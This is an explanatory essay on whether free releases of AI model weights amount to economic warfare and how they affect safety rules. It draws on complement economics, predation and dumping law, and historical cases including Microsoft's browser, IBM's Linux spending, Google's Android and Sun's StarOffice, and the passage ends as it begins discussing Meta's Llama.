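# Open-weight AI releases as economic warfare and their effect on safety rules

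## What an open-weight release is and when giving a product away pays

An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights, the numerical parameters it learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Companies in several countries release models this way, and since 2025 most of the strong ones have come from China. The leading American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, charge for access to models whose weights they keep private. A free model of similar quality takes customers from them or forces them to lower their prices, so some people call the releases economic warfare. Others see them as a business tactic that software companies have used for decades. The releases also matter for safety, because a company or country that holds back a dangerous model achieves less when somebody else publishes a similar one.

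### Weights, open and closed

Training a model means adjusting its weights, often many billions of them, until it predicts its training data well. Developers and regulators measure the scale of training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Once a model is trained, copying its weights costs almost nothing.

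A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Users send it requests through a chat page or an interface for other software, and the developer can monitor their use, change the model or withdraw it. Even without a copy of it, a competitor can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation.

An open-weight model is one that other people can run on their own machines. It is not necessarily open source in the older sense, because most developers publish the weights but keep the training data and training code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses the narrower term "open-weight" for this reason. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) represents openness on a scale from 0, where the developer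 releases nothing, to 1, where it publishes every component and sets no limits on use.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never recall them, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written on behalf of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down a model's page, which stops many casual users, but people who already have the file can keep it, run it and post it elsewhere.

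After releasing a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them, see who uses the model, trace misuse to its source, or make anyone install a repair. Malicious users can retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Tse and colleagues add that retraining for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken the safeguards. Licence terms do little to solve these problems. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese users allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway, according to Özcan and colleagues. The very largest models take so much hardware and skill to run and retrain that the main worry is misuse by well-resourced actors.

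Open models are still worth having. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company, researchers can inspect the parameters directly, and developers can adapt a model to a language that no large company supports.

Publishing a model's weights also sets its price at zero for good, and competitors know it, whereas a company that offers a closed model for free can start charging for it next month. A company that has published one model's weights can still keep the next version private.

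### Spolsky's argument about complements

The usual explanation for why a company would give away something so expensive comes from Joel Spolsky's essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002), published on his website Joel on Software. Spolsky, a programmer who had worked at Microsoft, wanted to explain why large companies with shareholders to satisfy were paying programmers to write free software. According to *Laws of Tech*, he probably took the idea from *Information Rules* (1999), by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

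A product's complement is something people buy along with it, as they buy petrol for a car. When a complement gets cheaper, demand for the product rises. Cheaper flights to Miami, for example, fill hotel rooms there and let the hotels charge more. Every company therefore gains when its product's complements are as cheap as possible. Spolsky calls the lowest price that can last the commodity price, which results when many competitors sell indistinguishable goods. He concludes that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." One way to do this is to give the complement away or pay others to make a free version, and Spolsky used this to explain why companies such as IBM spent money on open-source software.

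Models and computing are the obvious complements in AI. A model needs processors to run, so a company that rents out processors gains when models are cheap. Companies that sell chips, cloud services, phones, advertising or consulting can gain in the same way.

Spolsky's essay describes two conditions for this strategy. First, the company must keep something scarce to sell. Spolsky's cautionary example is Sun, a hardware maker that supported free software and also developed Java, a system for running the same program on any machine. Free software made Sun's computers more attractive, but Java made them interchangeable with everyone else's, so in Spolsky's view Sun was working to turn both halves of its business into commodities. Second, the free product must be a real replacement for the paid one. A hard drive from an IBM computer worked immediately in a Dell, but a single keyboard shortcut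 kept Spolsky from changing browsers. Models fall between these cases. A program that sends text to one model can usually send it to another with few changes, though differences in quality, contracts and habit keep some customers from switching.

Spolsky argued from cases, and he admitted that one of them, the browser company Netscape, may have had no such plan and just followed its developers. Habibi (2025) studies the question more systematically in *Open Sourcing GPTs*. In most of the economic literature he reviews, the main reason for opening software is also to sell complementary products. Other reasons include setting standards, showing off technical skill and learning from users. In his own data on major language models, each 10-point lead (out of 100) over the best existing open model was associated with a fall of 10 to 11 percentage points in the likelihood of open release. Large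 technology companies were about 20% more likely to open a model than other businesses. Both findings fit Spolsky's argument, since a company with a clear lead has the most to earn by charging and a large company has the most other products to sell. However, they are correlations and predate the Chinese releases of 2025. Habibi also explains open releases differently from Spolsky. In his theory, a company opens a model so that outsiders will improve it faster, which benefits the company's applications.

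### A worked example

A small calculation shows when the tactic pays. Suppose buyers need one unit of a model together with one unit of computing, and care only about the total price. Demand is

Q = 100 − (model price + computing price),

and neither product costs anything to supply. One company sells the only model and another sells all the computing.

Each company sets its own price and takes the other's as given. If computing is priced at *c* and the model at *m*, the model seller earns *m* × (100 − *c* − *m*), which is highest when *m* is half of 100 − *c*. The computing seller sets *c* in the same way, given *m*. The only prices at which neither company can earn more by changing its own are 33.3 each. Buyers then pay 66.7 per unit for the two together and buy 33.3 units, so each company earns 33.3 × 33.3, or 1,111.

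Now the computing seller develops an equally good model and releases it free, so no one will pay for the other model. Demand is now 100 minus the price of computing, so the seller charges 50, sells 50 units and earns 2,500. Its income has risen by 1,389, so the release is profitable if developing and publishing the model costs less than that.

| Situation | Model price | Computing price | Units sold | Model seller earns | Computing sellers earn |
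|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate monopolists | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Equal model released free | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Computing at cost, model for sale | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Computing at cost, equal model free | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Buyers also gain, because the price falls from 66.7 to 50 and more of them buy. The two companies together earned 2,222 before the release, and the computing seller alone earns 2,500 after it, so only 278 of its 1,389 gain is new profit. The other 1,111, four fifths of the gain, is money the model seller used to make. An entirely commercial release can therefore eliminate a competitor's income and look to that competitor exactly like an attack.

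The result depends on the computing seller's power over its own price. If many companies offer the same computing, competition pushes its price down to cost, which is zero here. The model seller then charges 50 and earns 2,500, while the computing companies earn nothing. If one of them releases an equally good free model, buyers get both the model and the computing at cost and take 100 units. The model seller loses its 2,500, and the company that released the free model still earns nothing and loses what it spent on the model.

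Most real markets lie between these extremes. Suppose competition holds the computing price at 10. Before the release, the computing companies together sell 45 units and earn 450. Afterward they sell 90 and earn 900. A company with a fifth of the market gets 90 of the extra 450, and the other 360 goes to its rivals. Open weights make this problem worse, because any company with suitable processors can download the model and rent it out. A cloud company that publishes a model therefore also increases demand for its rivals' clouds, unless it has some advantage in running that model or enough spare capacity to win most of the new business.

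The seller's earnings also depend on quality. If the closed model is worth 10 more than the free one to every buyer, its seller can still charge just under 10. With computing priced at 50, the seller sells about 50 units and earns nearly 500. The free model thus limits the price of the better one to the value of the difference in quality. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones, so their owners can still charge for that lead as long as they keep improving their models.

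A company with no complement is in a weaker position. In the game that Qiu and colleagues analyse, the developer of a fully open model gives up usage fees but gains reputation, and users bear the cost of running the model. Developers give up more by opening a better model, so they keep strong models closed and release weaker ones partly open. This pattern matched the releases that Qiu and colleagues examined, but it doesn't explain why a company would publish a strong model with no obvious product alongside it.

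### Predation and dumping

Critics of free models often make two older accusations, predation and dumping. The law treats the two differently, and neither is the same as commoditising a complement.

Predation is taking a loss to drive out a competitor in the hope of recovering it later through higher prices. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the cigarette maker Liggett accused a rival of selling generic cigarettes below cost to push Liggett into raising its own prices. The US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must prove both that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the accused company had a realistic prospect of earning the loss back, with interest, from prices above the competitive level. Harm to a rival is not enough, because US antitrust law protects competition rather than individual competitors, and buyers benefit from the low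 prices if the predator never gets to raise them.

Brown & Williamson had 11 to 12% of the cigarette market. For it to recover each dollar it lost on cheap cigarettes, the industry would have had to earn about nine dollars extra later, because other companies would have collected most of the benefit. Anyone who publishes a model in order to ruin the closed ones faces the same problem, since any later rise in prices would benefit every surviving seller.

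A court has already considered whether giving software away can be predatory pricing. Daniel Wallace, who wanted to sell an operating system, sued IBM and two other companies, arguing that nobody could compete with Linux at a price of zero. In *Wallace, Daniel v. Int'l Business*, the judge, Easterbrook (2006), described predation as three stages: low prices, then the exit of competitors, then monopoly prices. Linux's licence keeps it and everything derived from it free for good, so monopoly prices could never follow. This reasoning applies only partly to AI models. A published model remains available to compete with whatever its developer later tries to sell, which makes it hard to recover the money lost by giving it away. But models become outdated within months, and most open-weight licences, unlike that of Linux, let the developer keep its next version private. A company could in principle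 publish its models until its competitors gave up and then stop releasing them, but it would still have to keep new competitors out.

In trade law, dumping means selling abroad below the home price or below cost. The investigating country has to show that the imports injure its own producers, but not that the exporter could recover its losses, so a complaint can succeed as dumping where it would fail as predatory pricing. When American competitors accused a group of Japanese television makers of twenty years of predatory pricing, the US Supreme Court sided with the Japanese companies in 1986, saying that such schemes are rare and rarely succeed. Open weights fit the definition of dumping poorly. They are free both at home and abroad, so only the below-cost test could apply. The normal remedy, an extra duty on the imported goods, is hard to apply to a free download.

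Choosing how to measure cost is the hard part in both areas. A model might cost $300 million to train and nothing to copy. Courts often use average variable cost, which covers only what changes with the amount sold. That is zero for this model, so a free release is not priced below cost. Long-run average incremental cost includes development, so by that measure every free release is below cost, even a harmless one. A third measure, average avoidable cost, covers what the company would have saved by not making the disputed sales. That includes the $300 million if the company trained the model in order to give it away, but only the small cost of publication if it had already trained the model for its own products. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2008 report *Competition And Monopoly*, which the department withdrew the next year, favoured avoidable cost on the ground that money already spent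 does not affect whether a further sale is profitable.

Antitrust law had trouble with cost-based pricing tests before AI. Jacobson (2009), in *Cost-Based Rules in the New Economy*, discusses a case about the HIV drug lopinavir, which Abbott in effect sold for $1.64 a dose and which probably cost five cents or less to make. A strict variable-cost test would have let Abbott cut the price to five cents, too low for any rival to recover its research costs. The court refused to apply the test. Jacobson, an antitrust lawyer, reviewed the alternatives and concluded that none works in every case.

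### The "no economic sense" test and economic warfare

Another approach looks at the reason for the conduct, which avoids having to choose a cost measure. Under the "no economic sense" test, conduct is suspect if it would have brought the company no profit apart from its effect in excluding competitors. A stricter version also requires the profit to match what the company would have earned from the lawful alternative. A related rule, the profit-sacrifice test, condemns a company that gave up short-run profit it could have made in a less harmful way. Critics object that this would catch almost any new factory. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly* rejected the profit-sacrifice test and accepted the "no economic sense" test as useful in some cases, but not as the only test. The report noted that conduct passes the "no economic sense" test if it earns even one dollar by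 itself, however much it harms competition, and that it is often hard to tell profit that comes from exclusion from profit that does not.

The release in the worked example clearly makes commercial sense for the monopolist. If its model costs 1,000, the release leaves it 389 better off, and it would gain just as much if the other model seller stayed in business and matched the price of zero. It never needs to raise prices later. The company with a fifth of a competitive computing market, by contrast, spends 1,000 to gain 90, a loss of 910. Its release makes no commercial sense unless it expects some further benefit or someone else is paying.

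If a government makes up the difference, the same reasoning applies one level higher. Let *B* be everything that the release brings to the government's own country, *C* its full cost, and *L* the value that the government puts on the rival country's loss. Support for a release is **economic warfare**, in the sense used from here on, when

*B* < *C*.

In other words, the state supports a release that would not be worth its cost if the rival country's loss counted for nothing. A government that weighs costs and benefits will do this only if *B* + *L* is greater than *C*. In the example, the closed seller loses 2,025, so a government that saw no other benefit and valued that loss at even half its size would consider the 910 worth spending.

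*B* can be large. It includes the publisher's profit, cheaper AI for domestic industry, and customers whom the country's companies win from foreign ones. Those sales count because they are a gain at home, however the rival feels about them. Which of these gains a particular state can count is an empirical question, and the answer for China is disputed. *L* includes only the satisfaction or advantage of seeing the other side weaker.

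A government may fund a release, direct it, or deliberately encourage it, and each form of support calls for different evidence. Any of them makes a release state-backed, but a state-backed release is economic warfare only if it also fails the test. A company that acts alone and for profit does not meet the definition even if it bankrupts a competitor. A state can meet it by spending money to hurt a rival, even if the attempt does not succeed. The one-dollar problem also applies to this definition. A government whose own gains barely cover the cost is not waging economic warfare by this standard, even if the damage abroad is enormous and the government welcomes it.

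### Safety regimes, unilateral restrictions and marginal risk

A **safety regime** is the set of laws, company policies and tests that determine whether and how a dangerous model may be released. For instance, it may require testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and forbid release above some level of ability. For open weights, safety depends almost entirely on the decision before publication, because the developer cannot monitor, repair or withdraw the model afterwards. Some precautions do remain in the published model. Removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although it may also remove useful abilities.

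A **unilateral restriction** is a limit that one company or country adopts without knowing that others will do the same. It is fully effective only for the adopter's own models. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can release, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Because copies cross borders immediately, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

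**Marginal risk** is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other available models and tools. The measure is sensible because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is easy to get, but it doesn't account for how small increases compound across releases. Ten releases that each raise some danger by 5% raise it by 63% together, though each could pass a test that allowed 5%. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a developer that stays slightly behind the best open model can report a marginal risk near zero every time.

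## Microsoft, IBM and Google: free software aimed at a rival

Software companies gave products away to weaken competitors long before anyone published the weights of an AI model. Microsoft did it with a web browser, IBM with Linux and Google with Android. Sun, the hardware maker in Spolsky's cautionary example, tried it with an office suite and failed. These cases are old enough to show who gained.

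### Microsoft's free browser

In the mid-1990s Microsoft earned most of its profit from Windows, the operating system on most personal computers, and Office, its word-processing and spreadsheet package. Netscape, a start-up, began selling Navigator, the first widely popular commercial browser, in December 1994. Microsoft released its own browser, Internet Explorer, in July 1995 and never charged for it.

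A browser complements an operating system, so giving one away might have been worth the cost just to make Windows more attractive. Microsoft had a more pressing reason, according to the *Findings of Fact* that Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the US District Court for the District of Columbia issued in November 1999 in the government's antitrust case against the company. People bought Windows because most programs ran on it, and developers wrote for Windows because most people had it. Jackson called the resulting obstacle to new operating systems the applications barrier to entry. Netscape's browser, Navigator, threatened to weaken that barrier because it ran on several operating systems and developers could write programs that relied on it instead of the system underneath. With enough such programs, buyers would stop caring which operating system they had. Microsoft feared that Windows would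 become a cheap complement to another company's product. Bill Gates, its chief executive, warned his colleagues in May 1995 that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system."

Navigator and Sun's Java were not yet an immediate threat to Windows. Together they offered developers fewer than a thousand programming interfaces, while Windows 98 offered nearly ten thousand. Jackson found too little evidence to say that they would have brought real competition to Windows by 1999 if Microsoft had not interfered.

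Microsoft first tried to talk Netscape out of competing. In June 1995 its representatives offered a "special relationship" if Netscape would build on Microsoft's internet technology in Windows 95 instead of supplying its own. Netscape declined, and Microsoft waited until late October to release a programming interface that Netscape needed, so Netscape's browser for Windows 95 missed most of the holiday season.

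Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year developing Internet Explorer and about $30 million a year marketing it. The development team grew from five or six people in early 1995 to more than a thousand in 1999. Microsoft also chose not to charge for the browser. The developers first considered selling it in an add-on package for Windows 95, and in 1997 some employees proposed charging for parts of version 4. Senior executives refused because charging would have slowed its adoption.

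Microsoft did not expect a free and equally good browser to be enough. Most people used whichever browser came with their computer or their internet provider's software, and fewer than 2% of the disks companies mailed out in bulk were ever used as intended. Microsoft therefore forbade computer makers to remove Internet Explorer from Windows and made deals with internet providers. In March 1996 AOL, the largest provider, agreed to build its software around Internet Explorer and to supply other browsers to no more than 15% of its subscribers. In return, Microsoft put AOL's icon in a folder on the Windows desktop, although AOL was the main competitor to Microsoft's own online service.

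Microsoft also agreed to pay AOL up to $2.1 million for moving existing subscribers to the new software, but the icon on the Windows desktop was worth far more. It brought AOL about 970,000 new subscribers in the year to June 1998, 11% of all who joined. Netscape could not match the offer because only Microsoft controlled the desktop.

### How much the zero price explains

Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, according to estimates that Microsoft itself used. Internet Explorer drew level in 1998 and reached 96% in August 2002, as Bekker (2002) reported in *WebSideStory*. Firefox, a browser descended from Netscape's, helped push Internet Explorer below 90% in both main surveys by March 2005, according to *IE Usage Falls Below 90 Percent in Both Major Surveys* (Bekker, 2005). By October 2025, Google's Chrome had 72% of desktop use and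 Edge, Microsoft's current browser, had 10%, according to *Google Chrome Dominates Global Browser Market with 72 Percent* (ITdaily, 2025). Several companies produced these figures using different methods, so only the large changes are meaningful.

| Date | Microsoft's browser | Netscape's browser or Firefox | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | about 5% | above 80% | US District Court for the District of Columbia |
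| November 1997 | 36% | 55% | US District Court for the District of Columbia |
| August 1998 | 49% | 48% | US District Court for the District of Columbia |
| August 2001 | 87% | 13% | Bekker |
| August 2002 | 96% | about 3% | Bekker |
| March 2005 | 90% | 6% | Bekker |
| October 2025 | 10% | 4% | ITdaily |

Between 1995 and 1998 Microsoft made its browser free, improved it, shipped it with Windows and signed restrictive contracts, all at roughly the same time. The trial evidence makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of the contracts from that of the other changes, because Internet Explorer was free to everybody while the contracts covered only some internet providers. The advertising company AdKnowledge recorded which browsers people used when its advertisements appeared, and could often identify their internet provider.

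| Internet Explorer's share among subscribers to | January 1997 | August 1998 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers with no restrictions | about 20% | about 30% | 10 |
| All providers | 22% | 49% | 27 |
| AOL and its subsidiary CompuServe | 22% | 87% | 65 |

If all subscribers had behaved like those of the unrestricted providers, Internet Explorer would have gained 10 points overall instead of 27. Those 10 points include the effects of better quality and pre-installation on new computers, so the zero price alone probably accounted for only part of them.

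The providers chose which contracts to sign, so this was not an experiment. However, all three groups started at nearly the same level, so AOL's subscribers do not seem to have liked Internet Explorer more to begin with. The effect of the default is harder to separate from the effect of the ban on promoting Navigator. AOL built Internet Explorer into its own software, and many subscribers might have stayed with it even if AOL had been free to advertise Navigator. *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice*, a separate statistical study of browser adoption by Bresnahan and Yin, also found that distribution with personal computers mattered more than technical progress.

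Quality mattered up to a point. The first Internet Explorer was free but clearly worse than Navigator. Its share began to rise quickly after version 3 came close to matching Navigator in late 1996, well before version 4 won many reviews. Once people saw little difference between the two browsers, most had no reason to look for the one they did not already have.

### What the courts condemned

Jackson thought Microsoft might have included a free browser in Windows, and spent nearly as much developing it, even without a strategic reason. Customers wanted web access, and IBM had already announced that its own operating system would include a browser at no extra charge. But he found that Microsoft would not have given the browser free to internet providers and Apple, or rewarded them for favouring it, except to protect Windows. The free browser in Windows therefore passes the "no economic sense"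 test, but the campaign to get other companies to distribute it fails.

The D.C. Circuit made a similar distinction on appeal in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). The judges held that antitrust law does not condemn even a monopolist for an attractive price, and they saw no ground to punish Microsoft for offering its browser free "or even at a negative price." They did condemn its exclusive contracts with fourteen of the fifteen largest internet providers in North America, for which Microsoft's only explanation was that it wanted developers to keep writing for Windows. They ruled against a deal that made Internet Explorer the default on Apple's computers, which Microsoft had obtained after Gates raised the possibility of cancelling Office for the Macintosh. The judges also found it illegal that Microsoft had left the browser out of Windows' standard tool for removing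 programs and had mixed browser code with operating-system code so that deleting one could damage the other.

Microsoft won on other points. The court reversed Jackson's ruling that Microsoft had tried to monopolise the browser market, and sent the claim about tying the browser to Windows back for reconsideration. It also cancelled his order to split the company in two, partly because he had given secret interviews to journalists during the case. The Justice Department later abandoned the break-up and settled for limits on Microsoft's conduct. By the time of the ruling, six years had passed since the first of the disputed acts, which the judges compared to an eternity in the computer industry. Two months later, Internet Explorer had 87% of browser use.

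The government had also made a version of the predation argument that could apply to AI companies. It argued that Microsoft, unlike an ordinary predator, never needed to raise the price of its browser later, because it recovered the loss at once by keeping its monopoly profits on Windows. Jackson did not find Microsoft liable on this theory and the government dropped it on appeal, so the D.C. Circuit never decided whether such a recovery counts.

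Users got a free browser, and competition improved both products. *The Microsoft Case*, an economic analysis that defends much of Microsoft's conduct, concludes that consumers benefited significantly from the free browser, its integration into Windows and the paid distribution deals. The US District Court for the District of Columbia agreed that the free price helped consumers but also found harm. Some businesses wanted Windows without a browser and couldn't get it, and other companies had learned that Microsoft would act against anyone who threatened Windows. This second harm is hard to weigh against the fairly easy-to-estimate value of a free browser, because nobody can price software that developers decided not to write.

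### Netscape's response

On 22 January 1998 Netscape made its browser free and announced that it would publish the source code of the next version. Its share of the browser market had fallen to about 60%, according to CNNfn's *Netscape frees up browser* (1998). Browser licences had supplied about 45% of its revenue in the last quarter of 1996 but only about 13% a year later, according to the press release reprinted in Baker's *Anyone remember this?* (2008). Netscape was therefore giving up little revenue. It hoped that outside programmers would improve the browser and that more users would bring customers to its server software and its website, Netcenter.

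Netscape was now trying to commoditise a complement too, but it had no large, secure income to support it in the meantime. Microsoft could pay for its browser out of Windows profits, while Netscape had to fund development and costly mass mailings from newer businesses. In November 1998, Netscape agreed to sell itself to AOL for $4.3 billion in stock.

AOL kept Internet Explorer in its own software even after buying Netscape. Its executives told the board that changing browsers would move the market from about 50/50 to 65/35 in Netscape's favour, but they wanted to keep AOL's place on the Windows desktop.

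The published code outlasted Netscape. Volunteers and former Netscape employees used it to build Firefox through the Mozilla project, so Microsoft again faced competition from a rival it had beaten, and no one could buy Firefox and shut it down. In 1998 analysts had told CNNfn that the giveaway would keep competition in the browser market alive. They were right, though it took about seven years to show in the figures.

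### IBM and Linux

IBM sold computers of every size and the services large organisations needed to run them. On 12 December 2000 its chief executive, Louis Gerstner, said the company would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001, covering everything from portable computers to mainframes (Wilcox, 2000).

IBM had not created Linux and did not own it. It hoped Linux would hurt companies that charged for operating systems, above all Microsoft, which sold Windows NT, and Sun, which sold a version of Unix. Gerstner pointed to estimates that Linux would overtake Windows NT by 2004, according to Linux Today's *Ch@nnelWeb*. He also questioned the future of proprietary versions of Unix, as the Linux news site LWN noted. IBM sold one of these, AIX, so it was prepared to undermine its own product.

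A free operating system left customers with more money to spend on IBM's machines and services. Linux could also run on all of IBM's incompatible product lines, so a customer could move a program from one to another. This created the same risk for IBM that Java did for Sun, because the customer could just as easily move the program to a Dell. IBM could accept that risk because it also sold services, which customers needed whatever machine they bought.

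Most of IBM's billion dollars probably paid for work on its own products and services rather than going to the Linux community. Lehrbaum (2000), in *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux*, reported that IBM planned to spend part of it on projects already under way among its 1,500 Linux developers. The head of IBM's Linux centre said in Computerworld New Zealand's *Will IBM Linux budget partially eclipse Sun* that none of it would go towards buying or creating an IBM version of Linux. The next month IBM promised another $300 million over three years for support services, which it could sell (Webster, 2001, *InfoWorld*). Four years later a columnist quoted by Webster (2005), in *ZDNet*, was still asking where the billion had gone, since little of it had reached the people behind Apache, MySQL and other free programs that IBM depended on. Spending on its own products and services would fit the tactic,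 since a company that commoditises a complement has every reason to invest in what it sells.

Linux became the usual operating system for servers, and Sun's business shrank until Oracle bought the company in 2010. It is hard to say how much of this IBM caused, because cheap servers with Intel processors were taking Sun's customers anyway and many other companies were contributing to Linux. IBM also had to share the gains. Any hardware company could install Linux, and the most successful seller of Linux support was Red Hat, a separate company that IBM bought in 2019 for $34 billion.

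IBM shared the cost of free software with other contributors. It could join a working project and pay for the parts it needed, while volunteers and competitors supplied the rest. A company that trains and publishes a large model usually bears the whole cost, so it needs a larger share of the benefit to break even.

### Google and Android

Google earns most of its money from advertising next to search results. When people began to use the internet on their phones, another company's operating system could have directed them to another search engine. Google developed Android, published its code and let phone makers use it free from 2008. This hurt Microsoft and other companies that charged manufacturers a fee for each device running their phone operating systems. Microsoft dropped the fee for small devices in 2014 and later left the market. Android now runs on most of the world's smartphones.

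Google does not publish separate accounts for Android. In January 2016 a lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google over its use of Java in Android, told a court that Android had brought in $31 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit. Oracle wanted a high figure because it was seeking a share, but even a much smaller sum would have covered the cost of giving the software away.

Anyone could copy Android and change it, including competitors, so Google needed some other way of making sure that phones led to its own search engine. It kept several important apps closed. One was the Play Store, from which most users outside China get their apps, and a phone without it was hard to sell. Google attached conditions to its licences for these apps. The European Commission examined three kinds of agreement, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) summarises:

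- To get the Play Store, a manufacturer had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser on its phones.
- To get the Play Store and Google Search, it also had to promise not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved.
- To get a share of Google's advertising revenue, a manufacturer or mobile network had to promise not to install a competing search service on an agreed range of devices.

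The promise about unapproved versions took away much of the freedom that the open code seemed to give. A manufacturer that already sold Android phones risked losing the Play Store on all its other models if it tried a modified Android on one. The Commission found, for example, that Google's terms had kept several large manufacturers from selling devices with Fire OS, Amazon's version of Android.

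In 2018 the Commission decided that the agreements formed a single strategy to protect Google's dominance in search, and fined the company €4.34 billion. The EU's General Court upheld most of the decision in 2022, but annulled the part about revenue sharing across a range of devices and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on 2 July 2026, more than eleven years after the investigation opened in April 2015, according to PPC Land's *Google loses 4.1 billion Android fine as EU court dismisses appeal*. The fine was less than a quarter of the profit that Oracle's lawyer attributed to Android by early 2016.

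Google argued that people used its search engine because it was better. The judges accepted the General Court's findings that users tend to stay with whatever app is already on the phone, and that Google had not shown that quality or preference alone explained their behaviour. They also ruled that a regulator does not always have to prove that the conduct could shut out a competitor as efficient as the dominant company. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, expect this to make abuse easier to prove in future cases. Like the American judges in the Microsoft case, the European judges objected to the terms attached to a free product, and neither ruling made it unlawful to charge nothing.

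### Sun's office suite

Sun sold workstations and servers that ran its own version of Unix. In 1999 it paid less than $100 million for Star Division, a German company that made StarOffice, an alternative to Microsoft Office. Sun targeted Office, one of Microsoft's two most profitable products, by giving StarOffice away and, in 2000, publishing its code under the name OpenOffice.org.

Millions of people used the free suite, but Office kept its dominant position and its price. Its strongest protection was that office workers exchanged documents with colleagues, customers and suppliers, most of whom used Office. OpenOffice.org could open their files, but complicated documents often lost their layout and some automated spreadsheets stopped working. Even on the Macintosh, a competitor's computer, about 90% of users who had an office suite used Microsoft's, according to a finding quoted by the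 D.C. Circuit.

If Office costs a company $300 per employee, and retraining people and repairing documents would cost $400, the company loses $100 per employee by switching to a free alternative. Sun could not cut its price any further without paying people to switch. Microsoft had done something close to that with the browser, by giving internet providers money and places on the desktop, but its task was easier because a web page looked much the same in either browser.

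Sun also lacked a good way to reach users. It had few dealings with personal computer makers, whereas many personal computers came with Microsoft's programs already installed.

Even if the suite had succeeded, Sun might not have earned much from it. Cheaper office software makes personal computers more attractive, but Sun didn't make ordinary ones, and most of them ran Windows. Sun did need an office program for its Unix workstations and its own employees, which may have justified the purchase. Most of the other benefit would have gone to computer makers and to Microsoft's Windows business. Damaging Office would have weakened a competitor without bringing Sun many customers, so this part of the plan resembles the definition of economic warfare, applied to a company.

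In 2002 Sun started charging for StarOffice, while OpenOffice.org stayed free. After buying Sun, Oracle stopped selling the suite and in 2011 gave the code to a non-profit foundation. Another group of developers had already started its own version, LibreOffice, which many people still use.

### Who gained and which incumbents survived

These companies met both of Spolsky's conditions. They had something else to sell, and their free products were good enough to replace the paid ones. Microsoft earned money from Windows, Google from search advertising and IBM from services. They also had the money to wait, which Netscape did not. Sun had hardware to sell, but its free office suite did little to make people buy that hardware.

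Even when a free product could replace the paid one, people mostly used what came with their computer, phone or internet subscription, so distribution mattered more than price. Models sold to programmers may be easier to displace than browsers were, because developers deliberately choose a model for each program. Chatbots on phones are more like browsers in this respect.

Microsoft and Google kept more of the gain than IBM because Microsoft controlled the desktop and Google controlled the Play Store, which other companies needed and could not copy. Both used that control to set conditions, which led to most of their legal trouble. A company that publishes model weights under a permissive licence is closer to IBM's position. It cannot require people who download the model to use its cloud or promote its other products, although it can keep valuable additions closed, as Google did.

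Free alternatives did less damage to companies that sold proprietary software than many had feared. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, by the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026), compares open-source software with today's open-weight models and describes how these companies adapted. Many customers kept paying because they wanted a finished system with training, documentation and support, rather than code they could inspect and change. Vendors also added managed databases, security and consulting, so customers were no longer paying mainly for a program they could replace for free. The market also grew, because free web-server software made websites cheaper to build, and those websites needed databases and computing power that other companies sold.

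Taboga also notes that some vendors made money from the free software itself. Microsoft, once openly hostile to Linux, now supports it on its cloud service, Azure. Amazon built a large cloud business around open programs it did not own. Oracle, whose main product was a paid database, acquired the developer of MySQL, one of the most popular free databases.

This evidence consists of examples, mostly of companies that survived. Taboga acknowledges that firms whose main product became free lost money because the profit moved to other parts of the industry. Large companies also find it hard to enter a new business while protecting an old one. In *Schumpeterian competition and diseconomies of scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson studied leading computer companies during the arrival of the personal computer and the browser. They concluded that conflicts between the old and new businesses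 are an important reason why some companies cannot succeed at both.

Microsoft and Oracle had large profits from existing customers to pay for the change. Netscape had the right idea, and by the end of 1997 about 87% of its revenue already came from server software, services and its website, but it stayed independent for only ten months after making its browser free.

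## Meta and Nvidia: American firms that gave models away

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published the models that many outside developers built on in 2023 and 2024. It paid for them with money from another business, as Microsoft did with its browser. In 2026 it began charging for access to its models, and it now publishes some but keeps the best ones closed. Nvidia, which makes most of the processors that AI runs on, instead publishes more than it used to, and the difference comes mostly from what each company sells.

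### Llama and the reasons Zuckerberg gave

In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum, and hobbyists were soon running the model on laptops. Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use that July. Llama 3.1 followed a year later. Its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the time.

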